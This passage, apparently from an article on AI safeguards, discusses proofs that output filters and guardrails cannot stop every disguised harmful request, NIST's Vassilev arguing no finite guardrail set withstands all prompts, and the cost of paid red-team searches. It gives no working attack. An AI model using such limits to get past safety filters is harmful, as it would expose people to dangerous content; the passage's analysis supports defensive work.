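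Checking the answer gives the defender a second chance, because a disguised request may still lead to an openly harmful answer. Ball and colleagues prove that this check also has limits, even when the filter runs for longer than the model. In their proof, however, recognising the harm is as difficult as solving the puzzle. That might be true of a business plan with a hidden illegal effect, but not of plain instructions for making a weapon.

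Apostol Vassilev of NIST reached a similar conclusion in 2026 with a different argument, a proof modelled on Gödel's incompleteness theorems that no finite set of guardrails withstands every prompt. Vassilev recommends that companies keep looking for new attacks and updating their guardrails until finding another attack costs more than attackers can spend. Overhead per token does not include the cost of this search. Sharma and colleagues paid their testers $95,000 in one programme. That is a modest sum for a large developer, but the developer has to pay for a new search whenever it changes the model or the safeguard.
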